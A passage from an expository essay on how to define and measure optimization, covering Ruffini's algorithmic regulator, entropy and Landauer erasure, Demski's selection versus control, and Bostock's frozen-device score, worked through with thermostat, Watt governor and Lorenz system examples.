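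P((W,R) | x) ≤ C · 2^(M(W:R) − Δ),

where C is a constant that depends on the description language. The proof gives every program of n bits a prior weight of 2^(−n). The probability of a pair is then about 2^(K(x) − K(W,R)), so pairs with a long joint description are improbable. The world itself must be about as complex as y or more so, because running it with the null regulator prints y. A large gap therefore implies a complex world, and the joint description can stay short only if the regulator shares much of that complexity.

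A regulator can produce a large gap while sharing little information with the world, so Ruffini's conclusion that this is exponentially unlikely doesn't follow. Suppose a world stores 1,000 irregular bits and prints them unless the regulator sends a 1, in which case it prints 1,000 zeros. A regulator that always sends 1 produces a gap of nearly 1,000 bits. But its program is only a few bits long, so it can share at most a few bits of information with the world.

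The theorem gives this pair a tiny probability, about 2^(−1000). But there are 2^1000 such worlds, one for each row of stored bits, and the theorem limits the probability of each pair separately, so the total can still be substantial. The limit also takes account of x but not of the contents of y. Somebody who has seen the 1,000 irregular bits already knows the world is complex, and has no reason to think the regulator holds a copy of them. Ruffini notes that the proof works equally well for blind and sighted regulators. A large gap can therefore come from the world's own dynamics, just as a large fall in entropy can.

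The framework also requires the world and regulator to be deterministic and closed to outside noise, and the record made without the regulator to be complex enough to leave room for improvement. In deep space that record is too simple, so the thermostat fails this test too. Since nobody can compute K exactly, Ruffini proposes compressing both records with the same ordinary compression program and comparing the lengths.

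Ruffini nevertheless counts an ordinary home thermostat as a regulator with a very compressed model, which includes the facts that heating raises the temperature and that the weather changes slowly. Ruffini's primer, *A Gentle Introduction to the Algorithmic Agent and Kolmogorov Theory*, goes further and calls a simple on-off thermostat an agent "in the strict formal sense", which means that it has a model, an objective and a planner. The thermostat's model distinguishes "cold" from "ok", its objective ranks "ok" above "cold", and its planner turns on the heat when the room is cold.

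The thermostat fits this definition only if each part can be extremely simple. The primer describes a model that compares its predictions with incoming data and revises itself, and a planner that simulates possible futures and selects the best, but an on-off thermostat does none of these things. *The Algorithmic Regulator* claims only that a regulator behaves *as if* it had an objective and a planner, and acknowledges that any deterministic regulator has a "policy" in the required sense.

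### Where the entropy goes

The lever seems to remove entropy without any help from information, but the bit's old value can't simply vanish. At the finest level of detail, the laws of physics are reversible, so two different states of the whole world never become the same state. If 0 and 1 both become 0, something else must differ afterwards according to which it was. For a single random bit, Daniel C's three ways of meeting this requirement look like this:

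| Type of optimization | The bit | The device's memory | The surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing waste heat | Random, then 0 | Unchanged | Gain at least 1 bit |
| Measuring | Random, then 0 | Blank, then the bit's old value | Unchanged |
| Using information already held | Random, then 0 | A copy of the bit throughout | Unchanged |

The lever can work in the first way, by leaving a trace of the old value in the motion of nearby atoms. *Maxwell's demon* works in the second way. It is an imaginary creature that controls a small door between two halves of a box of gas, and it collects all the gas on the right by opening the door only for molecules coming from the left. A molecule now on the right may have started there or come through the door, and only the demon's memory can record which. The entropy of its memory therefore rises by at least as much as the entropy of the gas falls.

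In the third case, the bit's entropy falls without the memory's rising, because the device uses up the mutual information between them. At the start, the memory and the bit each have 1 bit of entropy, but they always agree, so together they also have 1 bit. Afterwards the bit is certain and the memory is still random, so the total is still 1 bit. The machine with the switch does the same after copying the bit, and Daniel C observes that the demon's work also divides into copying information and then using it.

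A device that measures repeatedly will eventually fill its memory. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit at temperature T requires at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *Thermodynamics of feedback controlled systems* (2008) explains that Charles Bennett used this result to reconcile such devices with the second law. A controller that works in cycles must erase its memory after each one, and the entropy it moved into its memory then leaves as waste heat.

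A demon can postpone the erasure by compressing its memory. If the memory has 1,000 cells and 300 are full, it can absorb another 700 bits from the gas. If the 300 full cells hold a simple pattern, such as "01" repeated 150 times, the demon could replace them with a short description and free most of the space. Daniel C's use of Kolmogorov complexity in place of entropy comes from *algorithmic thermodynamics*. In that theory, a device's remaining capacity to optimize is therefore a property of the physical state of its memory. The same reasoning applies to waste heat, which a device can compress before releasing it but not after it has mixed with the surroundings. The capacity still depends slightly on the description language, and a device may be unable to use all of it, since no program can always find the shortest description.

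In Touchette and Lloyd's original proof, the entropy X loses equals the entropy everything else gains, plus the mutual information between them beforehand, minus the mutual information between them afterward. Whether narrowing requires information therefore depends partly on how much of the world X includes. If X is a single bit or the air in a room, the rest of the environment can absorb the entropy, so the device needs no information about X. If X is everything outside the device, only the device can absorb it. A device that starts with a blank memory and narrows its whole environment must therefore end up with a record of the environment's earlier state that is at least as large as the entropy it removed.

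## What the device is compared with

Most of the measures of narrowing and improbability compare the world as it is with a world without the device, but "without the device" can mean several things. Suppose a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees. If somebody takes it off the wall and leaves the wires loose, the room may be at 8 degrees the next morning, and by that comparison the thermostat warms the room by 12 degrees. If they twist the wires together instead, the heater will run all night and the room may reach 30, which would mean the thermostat cools the room by 10.

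In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski, who suggested the bottle cap example, discusses why this problem affects some optimizers more than others. A program that designs bridges by trying thousands of plans and keeping the best has an explicit set of options, so an observer can compare its choice with a plan picked at random. Demski calls this *selection*. Thermostats and guided missiles are examples of *control*. Each takes only one path through the world, so the alternatives are hypothetical and it is much less clear which should be the baseline.

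One critic pointed out that Yudkowsky's baseline, a world with no optimizer, also requires identifying the optimizer first. Suppose a friend is driving a visitor to the airport through a strange city. The visitor can't predict any of the turns but expects to arrive on time. To score the driving, the visitor has to work out that the friend is the agent, then imagine a car that turns at random, ignoring the friend's purpose but keeping everything else they know about the city.

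In a series of LessWrong posts from 2022 and 2023, Bostock tried to define optimization without referring to a default action or to the device's nonexistence. The definition was also meant not to rely on repeated action, because a device that acts only once might still be an optimizer; on uncertainty, so that it would apply in a fully predictable universe; or on absolute time, because relativity gives distant observers no common "now".

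### Pairing settings with temperatures at random

Bostock's first method leaves the thermostat in place but breaks the correlation between its setting and the room's temperature. In the simplest model, the room is hot, warm or cold and the thermostat is on high, low or off. "High" warms the room by one level, "low" keeps it at the same level and "off" lets it cool by one level, except that a hot room can't get hotter or a cold one colder. The thermostat's setting updates at the same time. Bostock compares a "dumb" thermostat, whose next setting depends only on the present temperature, with a smarter one, whose next setting also depends on its present setting.

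| Now | Next, with the dumb thermostat | Next, with the smart thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Hot, high | Hot, off | Hot, off |
| Hot, low | Hot, off | Hot, off |
| Hot, off | Warm, off | Warm, low |
| Warm, high | Hot, low | Hot, low |
| Warm, low | Warm, low | Warm, low |
| Warm, off | Cold, low | Cold, low |
| Cold, high | Warm, high | Warm, low |
| Cold, low | Cold, high | Cold, high |
| Cold, off | Cold, high | Cold, high |

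The two thermostats differ in only two rows. When a cold room is about to become warm, the dumb thermostat stays on high and overshoots, while the smart one switches to low in time.

In Bostock's convenient starting point, the thermostat is on high in a cold room, low in a warm one and off in a hot one, each with a chance of one in three. After one step the room is certain to be warm. Breaking the correlation means keeping the same chances for each setting and each temperature but pairing them at random, so that "high" is as likely in a hot room as in a cold one. With the dumb thermostat, the combined state of room and thermostat then has an entropy of 2.7 bits after one step, compared with 1.6 bits if the correlation is left intact. The difference of 1.1 bits is the thermostat's score. The smart thermostat scores 2.2 bits.

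These scores depend heavily on the starting point. If the dumb thermostat is on high in a hot room and off in a cold one, it scores 1.1 bits again, although after one step the hot room is still hot and the cold one still cold. Any perfect match between settings and temperatures makes the combined state less uncertain, whether or not it corrects the temperature. The scores also include uncertainty about the thermostat itself. If they measured only uncertainty about the temperature, both thermostats would score 1.6 bits from Bostock's starting point.

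Bostock therefore tried a more neutral start, with all nine combinations equally likely. The system runs normally for one step, letting the thermostat produce whatever correlation it naturally would. The observer then breaks this correlation in one copy of the system, leaves it intact in the other, and runs both for one more step.

| Entropy in bits | Dumb | Smart |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation intact, before the step | 2.73 | 2.20 |
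| Correlation intact, after the step | 2.73 | 0.99 |
| Correlation broken, before the step | 3.17 | 3.02 |
| Correlation broken, after the step | 2.73 | 2.09 |

After the step, breaking the correlation makes no difference for the dumb thermostat and a difference of 1.1 bits for the smart one. This fits their behaviour. Unless it starts in a warm room on low, the dumb thermostat ends up cycling the room endlessly from hot to warm to cold and back. The smart one always brings the room to warm within three steps and keeps it there.

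However, 0.8 of the smart thermostat's 1.1 bits were there before the step, because the correlation already made the intact copy less uncertain than the broken one. This 0.8 bits is the mutual information between setting and temperature. Subtracting it leaves 0.3 bits, which Bostock calls the adjusted score. This score measures how much further entropy falls during the step because of the correlation. The dumb thermostat's adjusted score is −0.44 bits.

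This method doesn't require imagining the device absent or having it act repeatedly, but it still requires a probability distribution. Bostock tried to remove that requirement too, by increasingly concentrating the starting probabilities on one state. As the starting state became certain, the adjusted score approached half the starting entropy, and both approached zero. A thermostat that has settled in a warm room on low also scores zero, because no uncertainty remains.

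Bostock then tried a thermostat whose temperature and heating power could take any value, but got stuck. On a continuous scale, entropy depends on the choice of coordinates and can be negative. A temperature spread evenly over half a degree Celsius has an entropy of −1 bit, but about −0.15 bits if measured in Fahrenheit, where the spread is 0.9 degrees. Using variance instead of entropy gave an adjusted score of zero every time. A linear thermostat, whose heating is proportional to the error, shrinks every patch of possible states by the same factor whether or not somebody has broken the correlation, so the two changes cancel when one is subtracted from the other.

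### Freezing the thermostat

The second method needs only one history of the world, the original history, and a small change to the environment, such as making the room a thousandth of a degree warmer at the start. The method applies this change twice. The first time, the thermostat responds as usual. The second time, it is frozen, so it repeats exactly what it did in the original history. If the thermostat is optimizing the temperature, the disturbance should fade faster when the thermostat can respond.

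Bostock's example is a linear thermostat. Write R(t) for the room's temperature at step t, d for the desired temperature and T(t) for the thermostat's state, which is the error it found one step earlier:

T(t) = R(t−1) − d

R(t) = R(t−1) − kT(t−1).

The number k is the thermostat's strength. The thermostat cools the room when T is positive, meaning the room was too warm, and heats it when T is negative, meaning it was too cold. Bostock set d to 25 degrees, started the room at 35 and ran the model for 1,000 steps.

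Let r(t) be the difference between the disturbed temperature and the original one. Subtracting the equations for the original history from those for the disturbed one removes d, and after the first step leaves

r(t) = r(t−1) − k r(t−2).

If r shrinks by a constant factor x at each step, then x² = x − k, or x² − x + k = 0. The larger root is

x = [1 + √(1 − 4k)] / 2,

and it soon dominates because the part of r that follows the smaller root dies away faster. For k = 0.01 the factor is 0.9899, and for k = 0.02 it is 0.9796. With a frozen thermostat, r(t) = r(t−1), so the disturbance never shrinks.

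The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the frozen thermostat's r to the responsive one's. After 1,000 steps it is about 14.6 bits for k = 0.01 and 29.7 bits for k = 0.02. Bostock was pleased that doubling the thermostat's strength seemed to double its score. The score only approximately doubles, because for small k the factor is close to 1 − k, so each step adds an amount nearly proportional to k.

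Bostock also found that the score did not depend on the size of the disturbance, and that adding a very large regular swing in temperature left it unchanged. The swing is the same in both histories, so subtracting one from the other removes it. The set temperature d cancels for the same reason, so a thermostat set to 5 degrees gets the same score as one set to 25. The score therefore measures how strongly a thermostat corrects disturbances, but not the temperature it is set to.

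A stronger thermostat does not always score higher. Above k = 0.25 it overshoots, and at k = 1 a disturbance of one degree cycles through the values 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 forever. The dumb thermostat is the k = 1 case with only three temperatures. Its score is zero whenever the disturbance is one degree in either direction but infinite whenever the disturbance passes through zero, so an observer who checked at one of those moments would call it a perfect optimizer.

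### A room that loses heat

In Bostock's model, the room has no walls through which heat could escape. Suppose instead that it loses a fraction c of the difference between its temperature and the outside temperature, R_out, at each step:

R(t) = R(t−1) − kT(t−1) − c(R(t−1) − R_out).

The disturbance now follows

r(t) = (1 − c) r(t−1) − k r(t−2),

and its factor is the larger root of x² − (1 − c)x + k = 0. With k and c both 0.01, a disturbance shrinks by a factor of 0.9798 per step if the thermostat responds and 0.99 if it is frozen. The score grows by about 0.015 bits per step.

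The outside temperature no longer appears in the calculation, so a linear thermostat gets the same score in a house and in deep space if c is the same in both. This is true even though a thermostat may narrow the range of temperatures in the house and widen it in deep space. The comparison also separates the thermostat's effect from the ship's natural tendency to return to the cold, because the ship has that tendency whether or not the thermostat is frozen.

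The score still depends on the building. If c rises to 0.1, the score grows by about 0.018 bits per step. This is because the thermostat responds to an earlier reading, so with a higher c its correction is larger relative to what remains of the disturbance. In a real spaceship, c would also vary with temperature, because a warm hull radiates heat much faster than a cold one.

Equal scores don't mean that the two places end up equally warm. The temperature settles where the heating matches the heat loss, at

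(kd + cR_out) / (k + c).

With k equal to c, the room settles halfway between the desired temperature and the outside temperature. If d is 25 degrees, it settles at 15 when the outside is at 5, but at about −123 in deep space, where the outside is at about −270. The thermostat in the frozen ship removes small disturbances as well as the one in the house.

### Why feedback lets its variable change

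The gap between the desired temperature and the actual one is typical of this kind of feedback. *Homeostasis and Causal Control* (Weinberger, 2025) examines it in the Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine. Two balls hang from arms on a spindle that the engine turns. If the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and close a valve, so less steam enters. If somebody connects another loom, the engine slows down, the balls drop and the valve lets in more steam.

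With the extra loom connected, the engine has to settle at a slightly lower speed, although textbooks usually describe the governor as keeping the speed constant. If the engine returned to exactly its old speed, the balls would return to their old position, and the valve would supply only the old amount of steam, too little to drive the extra loom. Weinberger argues that the governor's important function is to match the supply of steam to the load, and that it can do so only because the speed is free to change. If somebody held the speed fixed by other means, the governor would no longer respond to the load.

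The heated room works in the same way. In colder weather the thermostat has to supply more heat, which it does only if the room is further below the desired temperature. Suppose the outside temperature drops by one degree and stays there. With k and c both 0.01, the room eventually becomes half a degree colder if the thermostat responds and a full degree colder if it is frozen. The ratio is two, so the frozen-device score, which measures how much the thermostat helps, is 1 bit however long the observer waits.

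Engineers call this *proportional* control. An *integral* controller also adds up its past errors and keeps increasing the heat as long as the room is too cold. It can bring the room back to exactly the desired temperature, so its score for a lasting change in the weather grows without limit. Weinberger gives a car's cruise control as an example, and points out that such a controller has to keep track of its target internally, whereas nothing inside the Watt governor corresponds to a desired speed.

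Weinberger extends the argument to the body. Blood pressure and temperature change between sleep and waking, and with the body's need for energy. An observer who judged a body only by how constant it kept them would count some useful adjustments as failures.

### Limited power and chaos

Real heaters have a maximum power. Bostock modelled a thermostat that responds proportionally between 24 and 26 degrees, heats at full power below that range and cools at full power above it. The score is zero while the room is outside the range, even though the heating or cooling is at full power. A room at 5 degrees and one at 5.001 warm at the same rate, so the difference between them stays the same whether or not the thermostat is frozen. The score becomes positive only when the room enters the range and the thermostat starts to adjust its power.

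To account for the whole temperature change, Bostock added up the thermostat's effect over many starting temperatures. Suppose a room can start anywhere between 5 and 45 degrees, and the thermostat can change its temperature by up to one degree per unit of time for ten units. The coldest room reaches 15 degrees and the hottest falls to 35, so the range shrinks from 40 degrees to 20. Bostock's calculation adds up the fraction of a small disturbance that the thermostat removes at each starting temperature, and gives 19.96. Halving the power gives 9.98, while halving the width of the proportional range hardly changes the result. The total depends on the thermostat's power, as one would hope, but also on the range of starting temperatures, which an observer has to choose.

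Bostock also applied the score to the *Lorenz system*, a set of three equations that began as a simplified model of convection in the atmosphere. Its variables are a, b and c (here c has nothing to do with heat loss), and a parameter ρ decides whether the system is calm or chaotic. When all three variables are close to zero, a and b change at the rates

da/dt ≈ 10(b − a) and db/dt ≈ ρa − b.

With ρ = 0.8, all three variables settle to zero, so the system seems to narrow the range of its own future states. Yet if we treat a as the device and disturb b, the score is negative. A rise in b pushes a up, which then pushes b up, so the disturbance lasts longer. Eventually, the disturbance shrinks to about 83 percent of its size in each unit of time if a responds, but to about 37 percent if a is frozen.

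Bostock welcomes this result, because a system can settle down without any of its parts optimizing the others. A disturbance in c was more of a problem because, for a short time, its effects when a was responsive and when a was frozen had opposite signs. Their ratio was therefore negative, and a negative number has no real logarithm. Ignoring the sign avoids this, but the score then doesn't distinguish an effect that the device has reversed from one that it has only reduced.

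With ρ = 28 the system is chaotic and the score fluctuates widely, though in most cases it drifts downward because the variables tend to amplify disturbances in each other. When Bostock froze a for only the first ten units of time, this drift stopped, as expected of a device with limited time to act. Repeating the calculation with smaller disturbances gave broadly similar curves, so the score seems to have a definite value even here, but its value at one moment is a poor predictor of its value soon afterwards.

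### Devices that respond to small changes

By 2023, Bostock had put the score in a general form. Let p be something in the past, f something in the future and A the device. Then

Op(A; p, f) = −log [ (df/dp if A responds) / (df/dp if A is frozen) ].

The derivative df/dp measures how much f changes per unit of a very small change in p. The formula uses the order of causes and effects but no shared clock, and it uses one actual history instead of a probability distribution. It still uses an imaginary alternative, the frozen device, but the device's own behaviour determines what that alternative is.

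A device that doesn't respond to p scores zero, because freezing it changes nothing. In this sense the score requires a device to have information about p. It comes close to the measure of "control power" that Demski imagined, which would rate bottle caps very low and thermostats high. A bottle cap does the same thing whether or not somebody shakes the bottle, so it scores zero if it leaks slightly. If the seal is perfect, both derivatives are zero and the score is undefined.

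Because the disturbance is tiny, a device can also get credit when it has a backup. Suppose a second heater switches on only if the room falls below 10 degrees. If the thermostat were removed, the second heater would take over, much as the champion would play go in Filan's absence, and the thermostat would seem to contribute little. But a disturbance of a thousandth of a degree at 20 degrees will not trigger the backup even if the thermostat is frozen, so the thermostat gets full credit.

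Two thermostats that both work all the time also get credit, although neither counted under Dovetail's test for regions. In a room without heat loss, if each has a strength of 0.01, a disturbance shrinks to 0.9796 of its size each step when both respond and to 0.9899 when one is frozen. Each thermostat therefore scores about 0.015 bits per step.

The liver is a harder case. If its owner drinks too much one evening, the liver goes on breaking down alcohol for longer, and the owner can still work the next day. A frozen liver would leave the extra alcohol in the blood, and the owner might lose a day's pay. The liver therefore has a positive score for income when p is the amount of alcohol. When p is the loss of a customer, the liver behaves as before and scores zero, but the owner looks for another customer and may score well. An observer can tell the owner from the liver by trying many kinds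 of disturbance, but one kind may not be enough.

Bostock also suggests a connection with utility, because the score for simple thermostats seems to behave like the second derivative of a utility function, which measures how sharply the function curves. The linear thermostat, whose score is the same at every temperature, fits this pattern if its utility falls with the square of the error, since that function curves equally everywhere. But the curvature is the same whether utility peaks at 5 degrees or at 25, so the second derivative can't be used to identify the thermostat's target temperature.

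### Choosing which part to freeze

In *Differential Optimization Reframes and Generalizes Utility-Maximization* (2023), Bostock tries to recover something like a goal by sorting the past into things whose influence the device removes and things whose influence it amplifies. Bostock calls the first group, which includes the room's starting temperature, the device's "victims", and the second, which includes the dial, "utility-function-like". Turning the dial up by one degree eventually makes a room without heat loss one degree warmer if the thermostat responds, but has no effect if the thermostat is frozen.

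The group can change with the choice of f. In the steam engine, the governor reduces an extra loom's effect on the engine's speed but creates the loom's effect on the flow of steam, since a frozen valve would not open further. Matching steam to load, which Weinberger considers the governor's main achievement, therefore gets a negative score.

A reader objected that listing what a device responds to does not reveal its objective. Both teams in a football match respond to the ball, but they want it in different places. The reply was that the ball belongs among the victims, because the players' efforts make its present position a poor guide to its later position. The position of the opponents' goal is a better example of something utility-like, since it affects where a team tries to send the ball. This puts the goal and the ball in different categories, but the observer still has to find out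 how each team uses the information.

All these calculations also assume that somebody has chosen A, a choice that Bostock admits the series had not dealt with. The difficulty is plain in the heated room, where the air affects the sensor, the sensor controls the heater and the heater warms the air. Freezing the sensor's signal or the heater's output breaks the same loop, so the sensor, the heater and the wire between them all get the same score.

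*Differential Optimization Reframes and Generalizes Utility-Maximization* tentatively suggests three ways to choose the boundary of A. An observer might look for a boundary that little information crosses. They might instead start with a very large A and remove its parts one at a time, keeping those whose removal greatly reduces what A controls, though Bostock warns that this may not always work. Or they might prefer a boundary for which past events fall cleanly into those A suppresses and those it amplifies.

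A clean split might not be enough to tell the device from its environment. Suppose the thermostat is an integral controller, which stores the running total of its past errors, and let A be the room instead of the thermostat. If somebody adds a little to the stored total, the heating changes, the room's temperature shifts, and the resulting errors bring the total back. If the room is held fixed, the total never recovers. The room therefore gets a positive score for optimizing the thermostat's memory. It also amplifies the weather's influence on that memory, since the weather can affect the thermostat only through the room.
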